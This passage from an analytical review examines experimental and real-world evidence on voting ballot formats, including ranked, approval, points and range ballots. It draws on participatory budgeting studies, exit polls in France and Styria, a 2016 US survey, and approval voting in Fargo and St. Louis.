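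Some groups may still lose more votes than the average suggests. New York first used ranked ballots in its city primaries in 2021. According to *More Chances, Fewer Problems*, ballot records from that year show that duplicated marks voided more ballots in districts with lower incomes and less education. In an exit poll for the campaign group FairVote after the city's 2025 primary, 96 per cent of voters said they understood their ranked ballot (Griffiths 2025, *NYC Exit Survey*). That figure is based on what voters said about themselves, and the error rate could still be much higher in a few districts.

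### Time, memory and ease in a budget vote

The participants in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* each used one of six formats to choose among 10 or 20 projects for an imaginary city:

- *Capped approval:* select up to five projects.
- *Threshold approval:* select every project that you would give more than 10 points if you had 100 to share out.
- *Knapsack:* select a set of projects that fits the budget.
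- *Points:* divide 100 points among the projects.
- *Ranking by value:* put all the projects in order.
- *Ranking by value for money:* put them in order of benefit per dollar.

Ranking by value for money took longest at every stage, from the tutorial to the vote itself. Dividing points and threshold approval had the next longest voting times. Capped approval was the quickest, followed by the knapsack and the ordinary ranking.

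After voting, participants were asked to pick the description that matched their task, spot a project that had not been on the list, and identify one they had supported. Those who passed received a bonus worth 75 per cent of their basic pay. On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each group passed. Pass rates were highest for the two ranking formats and lowest for the points format, and the length of the list made almost no difference.

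The researchers read failure as a sign that a format was tiring or confusing, but the third question was harder for some formats than for others. Approval voters had to recognise one project they had selected among three they had not. Points voters had to remember which project got the *most* points, and the other three might also have received some. Ranking voters faced a similar question and did best, so the wording can't fully explain the differences. But every ranking has a single top project, while someone who shares out 100 points may have two projects tied for the top with 30 each.

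Participants' ratings of ease only partly matched how long they took to vote. They rated the points format as quite easy, although it was one of the slowest and the one in which they remembered their votes worst. They rated the value-for-money format hardest by a clear margin, yet it had a high pass rate, perhaps because people remember a ballot better when they spend a long time on it. Slow voting may therefore reflect confusion in one format and careful thought in another.

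The interface also matters. Earlier research by Goel and colleagues found value-for-money judgements less demanding than other formats, but participants saw only two projects at a time. Ordering 20 projects by value for money is much more work.

Participants also rated capped approval highest for capturing their preferences, significantly ahead of the points format. This is odd because dividing 100 points also shows which projects a voter would select, while five ticks do not show how the voter would divide the points. The researchers suggest that people may have confused how well a format captured their preferences with how easy it was to use. Each participant had also used only one format, so they could not compare it with the others.

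### Ratings from people who tried every format

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, 180 students voted on the same 24 projects for Zurich in six ballot formats and then rated all six. In the researchers' codes for the formats, S stands for select, N for any number, D for distribute and R for rank.

| Code | What the voter does | Projects supported, on average | Average place when students recommended a format |
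|---|---|---|---|
| SN | Selects any number of projects | 10.6 | 4.93 |
| S5 | Selects exactly five | 5.0 | 3.93 |
| D5 | Distributes 5 points | 3.5 | 4.38 |
| D10 | Distributes 10 points | 5.2 | 3.11 |
| S5R | Selects five and ranks them, for 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points | 5.0 | 2.31 |
| S5D10 | Distributes 10 points among the five from S5R | 4.7 | 2.36 |

A place of 1 would mean that every student recommended that format first. Students found SN, an ordinary approval ballot, the easiest of the six formats, with an average rating of 3.25 on a five-point scale, against 1.71 for D5, the hardest. Yet they thought SN captured their preferences worst, and they recommended it last. In explaining why they ranked it at the bottom, 105 students wrote that SN gave them no clear way to set priorities, and 38 found it overwhelming.

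Each extra point students gave a ballot format for expressing their preferences well went with a recommendation nearly a whole place higher, while an extra point for ease made no detectable difference. Students found ranking five projects about as easy as selecting five (p = 0.19) and much better for showing what they wanted.

Everyone used the formats in the same order, so practice may have helped students with the later ones, although they did not rate later formats as easier than earlier ones. S5D10 also reused the five projects from the previous screen, so students did not have to choose them again. The students were young and highly educated, and many wrote detailed comments, so they may have had more patience with points and rankings than most voters.

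Students' choices shifted a little between formats. Only 41 per cent selected the same five projects on the S5 and S5R ballots, although 77 per cent changed at most one. With 24 projects to choose from, many students seem to have had three or four firm favourites and several others they might have picked to complete the five.

The two budget experiments had different results on which format lets people express themselves best. Capped approval came first in one, while ranking and points did much better in the other. The tasks explain some of this, since ranking five projects is much less work than ranking 20, and sharing out 10 points is less work than sharing out 100. The chance to compare formats probably explains some of it too, because a voter who has just ranked five projects can see that ticks don't show which of the ticked projects they prefer.

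### From many projects to one winner

Results about budget votes only partly apply to single-winner elections. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, point out that a budget vote in which every project costs the same is an election with several winners. If the money covers only one project, the vote becomes a single-winner election, like the village's choice between a library, a park and a car park.

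Shorter lists take less effort to rank. A villager can rank three options almost as quickly as marking one, so the long times for rankings of 10 or 20 projects are a poor guide to a three-way vote. With three options, limits such as "select five" have no purpose, and the knapsack and value-for-money formats need options with prices. The complaint that ticks can't show priorities still applies, and it may matter even more with one winner, because each extra tick goes to a direct rival of the voter's favourite.

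Voters also use the number of winners as a clue to how many marks to make. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design for proportional representation* (2026) describes tests with 11 people in Connecticut and Pennsylvania, who voted in contests for three seats. Seven people ranked exactly three candidates on a ballot that allowed five ranks, and nine ticked exactly three on an approval ballot that allowed any number. Several found it confusing that the number of seats differed from the number of marks allowed, and one worried that extra ticks would disqualify the ballot.

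If people carried this habit into an election with one winner, many would tick only one option, as they would on a single-choice ballot. Clear instructions can probably weaken the habit. The Zurich students ticked more than ten projects on average after reading that their vote would be valid whether they chose many or few.

### Does a more expressive ballot bring people to vote?

Some people vote mainly to say what they think, since a single vote hardly ever decides a large election. Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira reasoned that such people should be more willing to vote when the ballot fits their opinion. They say one ballot has more expressive power than another if voters can use it to express every opinion the other allows and at least one more. By this definition, approval ballots have more expressive power than single-choice ballots. The Borda count and the single-choice ballot can't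 be compared this way, because a full ranking can't express "the library, and I don't care about the rest".

One hybrid ballot is a modified Borda count that also lets voters tie two favourites. With three options, a voter can give 2, 1 and 0 points; 1, 1 and 0; or 1, 0 and 0.

The experiment measured how well each ballot fit a voter's preferences by counting the differences between the voter's real ranking and the one on the ballot. For a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, a single cross for A is one step away because it treats B and C as equal, and ticking A and B is one step away because it treats A and B as equal. The hybrid ballot matches this ranking exactly. Approval therefore helps only voters who like two options equally, and 93 per cent of participants in this experiment had a strict ranking.

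In May 2020, 1,977 people in Britain ranked three policies for ending the first COVID-19 lockdown and then voted on them with a randomly assigned ballot. Their vote counted in the published result only if they agreed to answer 25 more questions for no extra pay, which took about four minutes. The researchers used this choice as a stand-in for turnout. Two groups also read about all three ballots before voting.

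| Ballot | Read about the other ballots? | Registered their vote | Could express their preference (1 = absolutely, 10 = not at all) | Complexity (1 = very easy, 10 = very complex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-choice | No | 80.2% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Approval | No | 82.9% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Hybrid Borda | No | 79.0% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Single-choice | Yes | 76.8% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Hybrid Borda | Yes | 83.0% | 3.3 | 2.9 |

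Ballot format made no significant difference to turnout among people who knew only their own ballot. Among those who had read about the alternatives, turnout was 6.2 percentage points higher with the hybrid ballot than with the single-choice ballot (p = 0.03). Bourgeois-Gironde and Ferreira conclude that a restrictive ballot discourages people from voting only if they know about the alternatives.

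The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the p-value suggests. Knowing about the alternatives changed the hybrid's lead from about −1 point to +6, but the standard error of that 7-point shift is about 4, so chance could produce it fairly easily. Among the 1,017 people who passed the researchers' checks for careful answers, the difference came mostly from single-choice voters, whose turnout was 74 per cent if they knew of other ballots and 85 per cent if they didn't. Disappointment with the single-choice ballot seems to explain this better than enthusiasm for the hybrid.

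The software prevented invalid ballots, but voters could still cast valid ones that didn't reflect their opinions. About 30 per cent of the hybrid voters marked something other than the ranking they had given minutes earlier, although the ballot allowed them to express it. Some may have voted strategically, and others may have misread the points or stopped paying attention. Voters whose ballots didn't match their rankings were less likely to register their vote. Similarly, in the smartphone experiment, inconsistent voters rated the more detailed ballots as less legitimate than consistent voters did.

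Afterwards, 68 per cent of participants said they would have liked to use the hybrid ballot, 19 per cent the single-choice ballot and 12 per cent approval. New America's *Choosing to Vote As Usual* reports two surveys in which Americans tried single-choice, approval, ranking and points ballots. There, by contrast, the single-choice ballot remained the most popular, especially among older people. Support didn't vary with education, but people who had already used ranked ballots in real elections liked them more, so familiarity may matter as much as difficulty.

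### Knowing how the marks are counted

After voting, the 11 people in the Center for Civic Design study read two short descriptions of a count and matched them to the ballots. One described a count in rounds that eliminates candidates and transfers their votes, as used with the ranking ballot. The other described a count that elects the candidates with the most votes, as used with the approval ballot and a cumulative ballot with three votes per person. Half of the participants matched them correctly, the same rate expected from guessing which description went with the ranking ballot.

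Some participants answered correctly by guessing that a more complicated ballot must have a more complicated count. Center for Civic Design's *Exploring mental models for understanding elections* reports that the 25 per cent threshold in the transfer count misled others into connecting that count with the approval and cumulative ballots.

On this evidence, marking errors and knowledge of how votes are counted aren't linked. The only marking errors were on four ranking ballots, yet most participants liked the ranking ballot best. The approval ballot had no errors but was the least popular. On a second version of the approval ballot, with a yes and a no column for each candidate, one participant asked whether a blank would become an automatic yes or an automatic no. The Center for Civic Design's *Exploring reactions to PR ballots* (2026) describes an earlier round with 24 New Yorkers, in which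 approval and cumulative ballots made voting easier for some people but left them worried about whether the count would be accurate.

The evidence on range ballots comes from voters' own reports of how well they understood the method. *Voters' self-assessed comprehension of voting methods* (Smith, 2013), published on a website that campaigns for range voting, cites a French exit poll of 1,256 people. Asked whether the principle of the method seemed clear, 79 per cent said yes for range voting and 67 per cent for approval voting. The difference is surprising, since an approval ballot requires less of the voter. Voters may have been used to the idea of giving marks from school. The poll question did not test whether they knew that officials would add up the marks, or how a blank would count.

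The Zurich students also rated how well they understood the usual count for a budget vote and the method of equal shares, which Aarau later used. About a third read a description of roughly 100 words for each. Of these, 87 per cent said they understood the usual count "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 49 per cent for equal shares. They still rated equal shares as fairer, and the descriptions widened its lead. The researchers did not test whether students who said they understood a count could use it to work out a result.

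## Real electorates asked to vote again on other ballots

In 1985, members of The Institute of Management Sciences received two ballots for the society's annual election, an official plurality ballot and an experimental approval ballot that did not count. Two contests had three candidates for one office, and the third had five candidates for two positions. *An Experiment in Approval Voting* (Fishburn and Little, 1988) found that approval voting would have produced different winners in two of the three contests.

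Fishburn and Little compared the two sets of ballots and found that both approval winners had broader support than the plurality winners they would have replaced. Neither change was the usual case of a majority splitting its votes between two similar candidates. Three contests in one professional society are too few to show how often approval voting elects a candidate with broader support than the plurality winner.

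### French presidential elections

Researchers in France invited voters to try other ballots at every presidential election from 2002 to 2017. The experiments in 2012 and 2017 showed how scales and labels change the marks voters give. In a 2014 paper, Baujard and colleagues used the 2012 data to study which candidates gain from a different ballot. They distinguished "exclusive" (polarising) candidates, whom many voters strongly like or strongly reject, from "inclusive" ones, whom many voters accept without strong feelings.

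*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports that ballots with a single mark favour exclusive candidates, while approval and range ballots favour inclusive ones. In France's official two-round system, an inclusive candidate who might beat any rival in the second round can fail to reach it. François Bayrou's results at Orsay in 2007 fit this pattern.

The 2017 round was much larger. At polling stations in five cities, 6,358 people filled in experimental ballots right after casting their official votes, and another 37,739 took part on a website. *Voter Autrement 2017 for French Presidential Election*, by Bouveret, Blanch and colleagues, describes the website. Each visitor filled in a range ballot, a ranked ballot and a second range ballot with a different scale. The scales ran from 0 to 1 (an approval ballot), 0 to 2, 0 to 3, −1 to 1 or −1 to 2. The ranked ballot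 was either an instant run-off or a Borda count in which visitors ranked four of the eleven candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The software chose each visitor's combination of ballots at random and shuffled the candidates on every screen.

Random assignment makes the website useful for comparing formats, but its results are a poor guide to who would have won. The researchers advertised it mostly through academic mailing lists and social networks, and party activists later spread the word. To protect privacy, they didn't check whether anyone took part twice. The large number of visitors doesn't solve this, because if one candidate's supporters are twice as likely to visit, that candidate's share will be just as inflated among 37,739 people as among 1,000.

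French participants have generally approved more than one candidate. On average, they approved 3.15 of 16 candidates in 2002, 2.23 of 12 in 2007, 2.63 of 10 in 2012 and 2.42 of 11 in 2017. In these experiments, between 11 and 26 per cent of participants approved only one.

### Two exit polls in Styria

On 24 November 2019, the day of the state election in Styria, Austria, researchers stopped voters outside nine randomly chosen polling stations in Graz, the state capital. The 937 people who took part, about 5.5 per cent of those who voted there, reported their official vote. They then ranked the six parties, marked the ones they approved, gave each a plus, a zero or a minus, and scored each from −20 to +20. The parties were the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ, the right-wing FPÖ, the Greens, the communist KPÖ and the liberal NEOS.

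Supporters of the Greens, the KPÖ and NEOS were much more willing to answer than supporters of the FPÖ. The researchers therefore weighted the answers by party, so that an SPÖ voter, for example, counted 1.34 times. They then applied nine counting rules to the weighted answers.

| Rule | Winner | Effect on the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Single-choice, using first places | Greens | NEOS comes last |
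| Fewest last places | ÖVP | Many voters who dislike the ÖVP put the FPÖ last instead |
| Majority run-off | Greens | Same order as single-choice |
| Instant run-off | Greens | Same order as single-choice |
| Two-way majority votes | Greens | NEOS rises, with very small margins against three parties |
| Borda | Greens | The FPÖ falls, and the ÖVP barely keeps second place |
| Approval | Greens | The FPÖ has by far the fewest approvals, and the other four are close together |
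| Combined approval | Greens | The FPÖ does badly, and the ÖVP, SPÖ and KPÖ are close together |
| Range (−20 to +20) | Greens | NEOS and the KPÖ gain, and the ÖVP and FPÖ lose |

The Greens won under eight of the nine rules, but the ÖVP had won the official vote at the same polling stations. The Greens would have beaten the ÖVP even under single-choice voting if everyone had voted for the party they ranked first.

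Strategic voting is the most likely reason. Of the 820 people who answered both questions, 113, or about 14 per cent, said they had voted for a party other than the one they ranked first. A tenth of these had chosen a party they ranked fourth or lower, which looks more like a mistake than a strategy. Without them, the share is about 12.5 per cent. Many Green supporters voted for the KPÖ, which was polling close to the threshold for winning seats, or for the SPÖ, which had a chance of joining the government. NEOS supporters often voted for parties that were certain of seats. Some of these reasons apply only when an election fills a whole parliament, because a race with one winner has no threshold that voters could help a weaker party reach.

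Participants approved 2.12 parties on average, and about a quarter approved just one. Nearly 94 per cent approved the party they ranked first. Answers were less consistent when the ballots asked for more detail, and fewer than two-thirds of participants gave rankings that matched their scores from −20 to +20. This partly reflects a strict test. Six parties make 15 pairs, and a voter failed by ranking one party above another but scoring it lower in any one pair. Giving two parties the same score did not count as a failure.

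The long scale had 41 possible scores, but more than 82 per cent of the marks were 0 or another multiple of five, as on the 0-to-20 ballots in Strasbourg. Between a third and a half of voters gave +20 to the party they ranked first, while about two-thirds of those who ranked the FPÖ or the ÖVP last gave it −20. This hurts a polarising party, because its opponents give it the lowest score more often than its supporters give it the highest. For example, if equal numbers of supporters and opponents give a party 15 and −20 respectively, its total is negative.

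In an exit poll of 955 voters at the previous state election, in May 2015, the order of the parties had varied even less between voting rules. This poll was separate from the online survey that Darmann and colleagues resampled. The SPÖ came first and the ÖVP second under eight of nine rules. Under majority judgment, a different party won by a small margin. Participants approved 2.02 of the eight parties on average, and about a third left their rankings incomplete.

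The researchers also used the 2015 rankings to sort the parties into four types, based on the share of voters who ranked each party in their top two places and the share who ranked it in their bottom two. They compared each share with the quarter expected if voters ranked the eight parties at random.

| | Under 25% put it in the bottom two | Over 25% put it in the bottom two |
|---|---|---|
| **Over 25% put it in the top two** | Popular: SPÖ, ÖVP | Polarising: FPÖ |
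| **Under 25% put it in the top two** | Medium: NEOS, KPÖ | Unpopular: Team Stronach, Pirate Party |

The Greens were on the border between popular and medium. They overtook the FPÖ under the Borda count. Scoring from −20 to +20 and majority judgment hurt the FPÖ more. A party's type can change between elections. By 2019, after the ÖVP had taken right-wing positions on some issues, voters' marks for it looked slightly polarised too.

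The two polls are hard to compare directly because the 2015 poll covered stations all over Styria, the 2019 poll covered only Graz, and support for the parties had shifted a great deal in between. But in both years, the FPÖ did worse when the ballot recorded opposition, and NEOS did better when it recorded mild support.

### The 2016 American presidential candidates

Igersheim and colleagues report a survey that ran from 3 November 2016 until noon on 8 November, the day of the presidential election. The polling company GfK contacted a representative panel of 4,181 American adults, and 2,347 gave usable answers. Each person voted on single-choice, approval, range (0 to 5) and ranked ballots, in random order. On the ranked ballot, which was counted as an instant run-off, they could rank up to three candidates. Participants also scored how much they honestly wanted each candidate to be elected,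 regardless of the candidate's chances.

The researchers split the participants at random into two groups. One group saw the nominees Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson (Libertarian) and Jill Stein (Green). Clinton won on all four ballots. The other group saw five more names, including Bernie Sanders, whom Clinton had beaten in the Democratic primary, and Ted Cruz, a Republican who had lost to Trump. The leading results in that group were:

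| Candidate | Single-choice | Approval | Range (average) | Honest score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 | 2.11 |
| Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 | 2.35 |
| Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 | 1.53 |
| Johnson | 4.5% | 12.2% | 1.50 | 1.07 |

Clinton won the single-choice vote and the instant run-off, which eliminated Sanders in third place. Sanders won clearly on the range ballot. The approval vote was effectively a tie, because Clinton came first in only 60 per cent of the random samples the researchers redrew from their data. Judging by the honest scores, Sanders was the Condorcet winner and would also have won a Borda count.

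The ranked ballots, however, put Clinton ahead of Sanders, with 51 per cent ranking her higher, although 54 per cent preferred Sanders in the honest scores. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that a psychological effect of the ballot caused the difference. The limit of three names may be a simpler explanation. A Trump supporter who disliked Sanders a little less than Clinton could fill all three places with other candidates, and the ballot would not record that preference.

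Clinton and Trump each received many 0s and many 5s on the range ballot, with few scores in between. Sanders's scores were spread much more evenly. On the approval ballots, 13 per cent of Trump's supporters also approved Sanders, and 5 per cent also approved Clinton.

American participants approved fewer candidates than French or Austrian ones. Those who approved anyone chose an average of 1.24 candidates from a list of four, or 1.73 from a list of nine. Almost three-quarters of those given the shorter list and half of those given the longer one approved only one candidate. Igersheim and colleagues think this is because Americans are used to elections with few serious candidates. The ballot's wording probably wasn't the cause, since it invited people to select all the candidates they wanted.

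The length of the list also affected approvals more than scores. Clinton's average on the range ballot was 2.33 with four candidates and 2.32 with nine, but her approvals fell from 50 to 40 per cent. Igersheim and colleagues describe the loss as similar for all four nominees, which is roughly true in percentage points, but the minor candidates lost a much larger share of their approvals. Clinton and Trump lost about a fifth, Johnson two-fifths and Stein more than half.

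The finding that Sanders "could have won" needs some caution. He wasn't on the November ballot, and his opponents had little reason to campaign against him that autumn. The survey also overstated Clinton's lead over Trump, putting it at seven points in the four-way single-choice vote, when she won the national vote by two. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed the survey, and one of the paper's authors worked there. These ties are a reason to look closely at the paper's recommendation that the United States adopt such ballots, though the counts are easy to check.

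### Broadly acceptable and polarising options

The French, Austrian and American studies all found that options many people can accept do better on approval and range ballots, while polarising options do better on single-choice ballots. This is partly arithmetic, because Igersheim and colleagues call Sanders inclusive based on how voters scored him on the range ballot, and someone with many middling scores and few 0s will have a high average. The studies also show that real elections have such candidates, that they can be strong enough to win, and that voters give them marks when the ballot allows it.

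Minor candidates also gain, but for a different reason. Voters who think a minor candidate can't win lose nothing by adding a second mark. Johnson's 12.2 per cent on the approval ballot was 2.7 times his single-choice share, while Sanders's share doubled and Trump's grew by a fifth. A candidate can therefore gain a lot proportionally without being widely acceptable. In Styria, neither of the two medium parties came close to winning.

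The pattern could partly reflect who volunteers, since weights correct only the parties' shares of a sample. If the ÖVP voters who stopped outside polling stations in Graz were more liberal than those who walked past, they probably scored the FPÖ lower, which would exaggerate its losses. The same pattern appeared in the American survey, which is less exposed to this problem because GfK recruited its panel to match the population. However, 43 per cent of the panel didn't finish that survey, and its results exclude them.

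It is harder to know what would happen if the extra ballots counted. In the American survey, people's range ballots closely resembled their honest scores. On average, they scored candidates slightly higher on the range ballot, and the increases tended to be larger for candidates on their own side. The theory of large elections recommends using only the top and bottom scores, but most people did not do this. If they had, a candidate who depends on middle scores would have needed enough of the voters who gave those scores to raise them to the top. The approval result gives a hint of this effect, because a range ballot that uses only the top and bottom scores works like an approval ballot. Sanders led Clinton by 0.4 points on the range ballot and was level with her on the approval ballot.

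Parties would also adapt. If a new ballot favours candidates whom many people accept, more such candidates will stand, and polarising candidates may soften their message. A survey taken after a campaign under the old rules can't measure these changes. Researchers can observe them in cities that have adopted approval voting, but that evidence has a different limitation.

### Approval ballots that counted: Fargo and St. Louis

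More than 63 per cent of voters in Fargo, North Dakota, voted to adopt approval voting in 2018, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). The city used it in 2020, 2022 and 2024 to elect its mayor, city commissioners and municipal judges, but not its school or park boards, according to Oxendahl's (2025) testimony to the state legislature. Voters in St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in 2020 for a primary whose top two candidates advance to a second election.

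The website approval.vote publishes counts from both cities, from *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020) to *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025). In the table, all write-in names in a Fargo race count as one candidate.

| Race | Places to fill | Candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Share approving the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 2 | 8 | 18,805 | 2.3 | 55.3% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 1 | 8 | 15,090 | 1.6 | 64.6% |
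| Fargo commission, 2022 | 2 | 16 | 15,090 | 3.1 | not given |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 2 | 8 | 14,781 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 primary | 2 go through | 4 | 44,571 | 1.6 | 57.0% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 primary | 2 go through | 4 | 34,945 | 1.4 | 68.2% |

The Center for Election Science's *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly* gives a lower figure for Fargo's 2022 mayoral race, 1.37 approvals per ballot. The candidates' shares on approval.vote add up to 158.5 per cent, which supports 1.6. Both of Fargo's 2022 races have the same ballot count, 15,090, so it probably includes people who left one of the races blank. The average among those who voted for mayor would then be slightly higher.

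The commission figures are high partly because two seats were open. In June 2026, after Fargo had returned to the old method, commission candidates received 37,942 votes and mayoral candidates received 21,627, according to *North Dakota Election Results*. That is about 1.75 commission votes for each person who voted for mayor. With eight names on the list, approval voting therefore seems to have added only about half a mark per voter, although the candidates and the turnout were different.

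The number of seats also makes the winners' shares easy to misread. Supporters of approval voting in Fargo pointed to the 2016 election, in which two commissioners won with 15 and 16 per cent of the vote. These are shares of all votes cast, and each voter could cast two. In 2026, the leading commission candidate received 17.6 per cent of the votes, a number equal to about 31 per cent of the people who voted for mayor. The approval percentages in the table are shares of ballots, so they can't be compared directly with the 15 and 16 per cent.

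In the 2025 primary in St. Louis, which used approval ballots, two-thirds of voters approved only one candidate. Cara Spencer received 23,826 approvals, and 61.2 per cent of these, about 14,600, came from people who approved nobody else. The mayor, Tishaura Jones, had 11,612 approvals in total. Spencer would still have come first on a single-choice ballot even if everyone who approved her and someone else had voted for the other candidate, assuming that people who marked one name would have marked the same name under the old system. She beat Jones again in the second election in April, with 64.1 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. The leader of the 2021 primary had also won the second election that year.

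Single-choice results can't show who would have won on approval ballots. Josh Boschee won Fargo's five-candidate mayoral election in 2026 with 10,103 votes (46.7 per cent) to Michelle Turnberg's 5,981, and the other three candidates shared 5,531. On approval ballots, Turnberg could have won if about three-quarters of the other three candidates' voters had approved Turnberg and none had approved Boschee, or if enough of Boschee's supporters had also approved Turnberg. Neither seems likely, but nobody can check because the official ballots don't record second choices.

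Even the St. Louis calculation doesn't account for voters who would have behaved differently under another format, or candidates who would have stayed out of the race. Each city used one format at a time, so no voter filled in two ballots and no group of voters served as a comparison. Elections before and after the change also had different candidates, issues and turnout. A second, unofficial ballot for research, which some North American cities have offered after participatory budgeting votes, would have provided a comparison.

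Fargo can no longer run such a test with approval as the official ballot. The state legislature voted to ban approval voting in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed the bill as an infringement of local control. Its sponsor, Ben Koppelman, tried again with the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which passed by 75 votes to 16 in the House and 38 to 8 in the Senate. The law prohibits approval and ranked-choice voting in elections for any local, state or federal office and voids conflicting local ordinances. A new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Reform Fargo, the group that had campaigned for approval voting.

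Koppelman's main complaint was that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide what they really believe. Supporters describe much the same tendency as electing the candidate whom most people can accept. The experiments give some support to the prediction both sides share, but they can't show whether Fargo's candidates hid their beliefs, because participants judged candidates who had campaigned under other rules.
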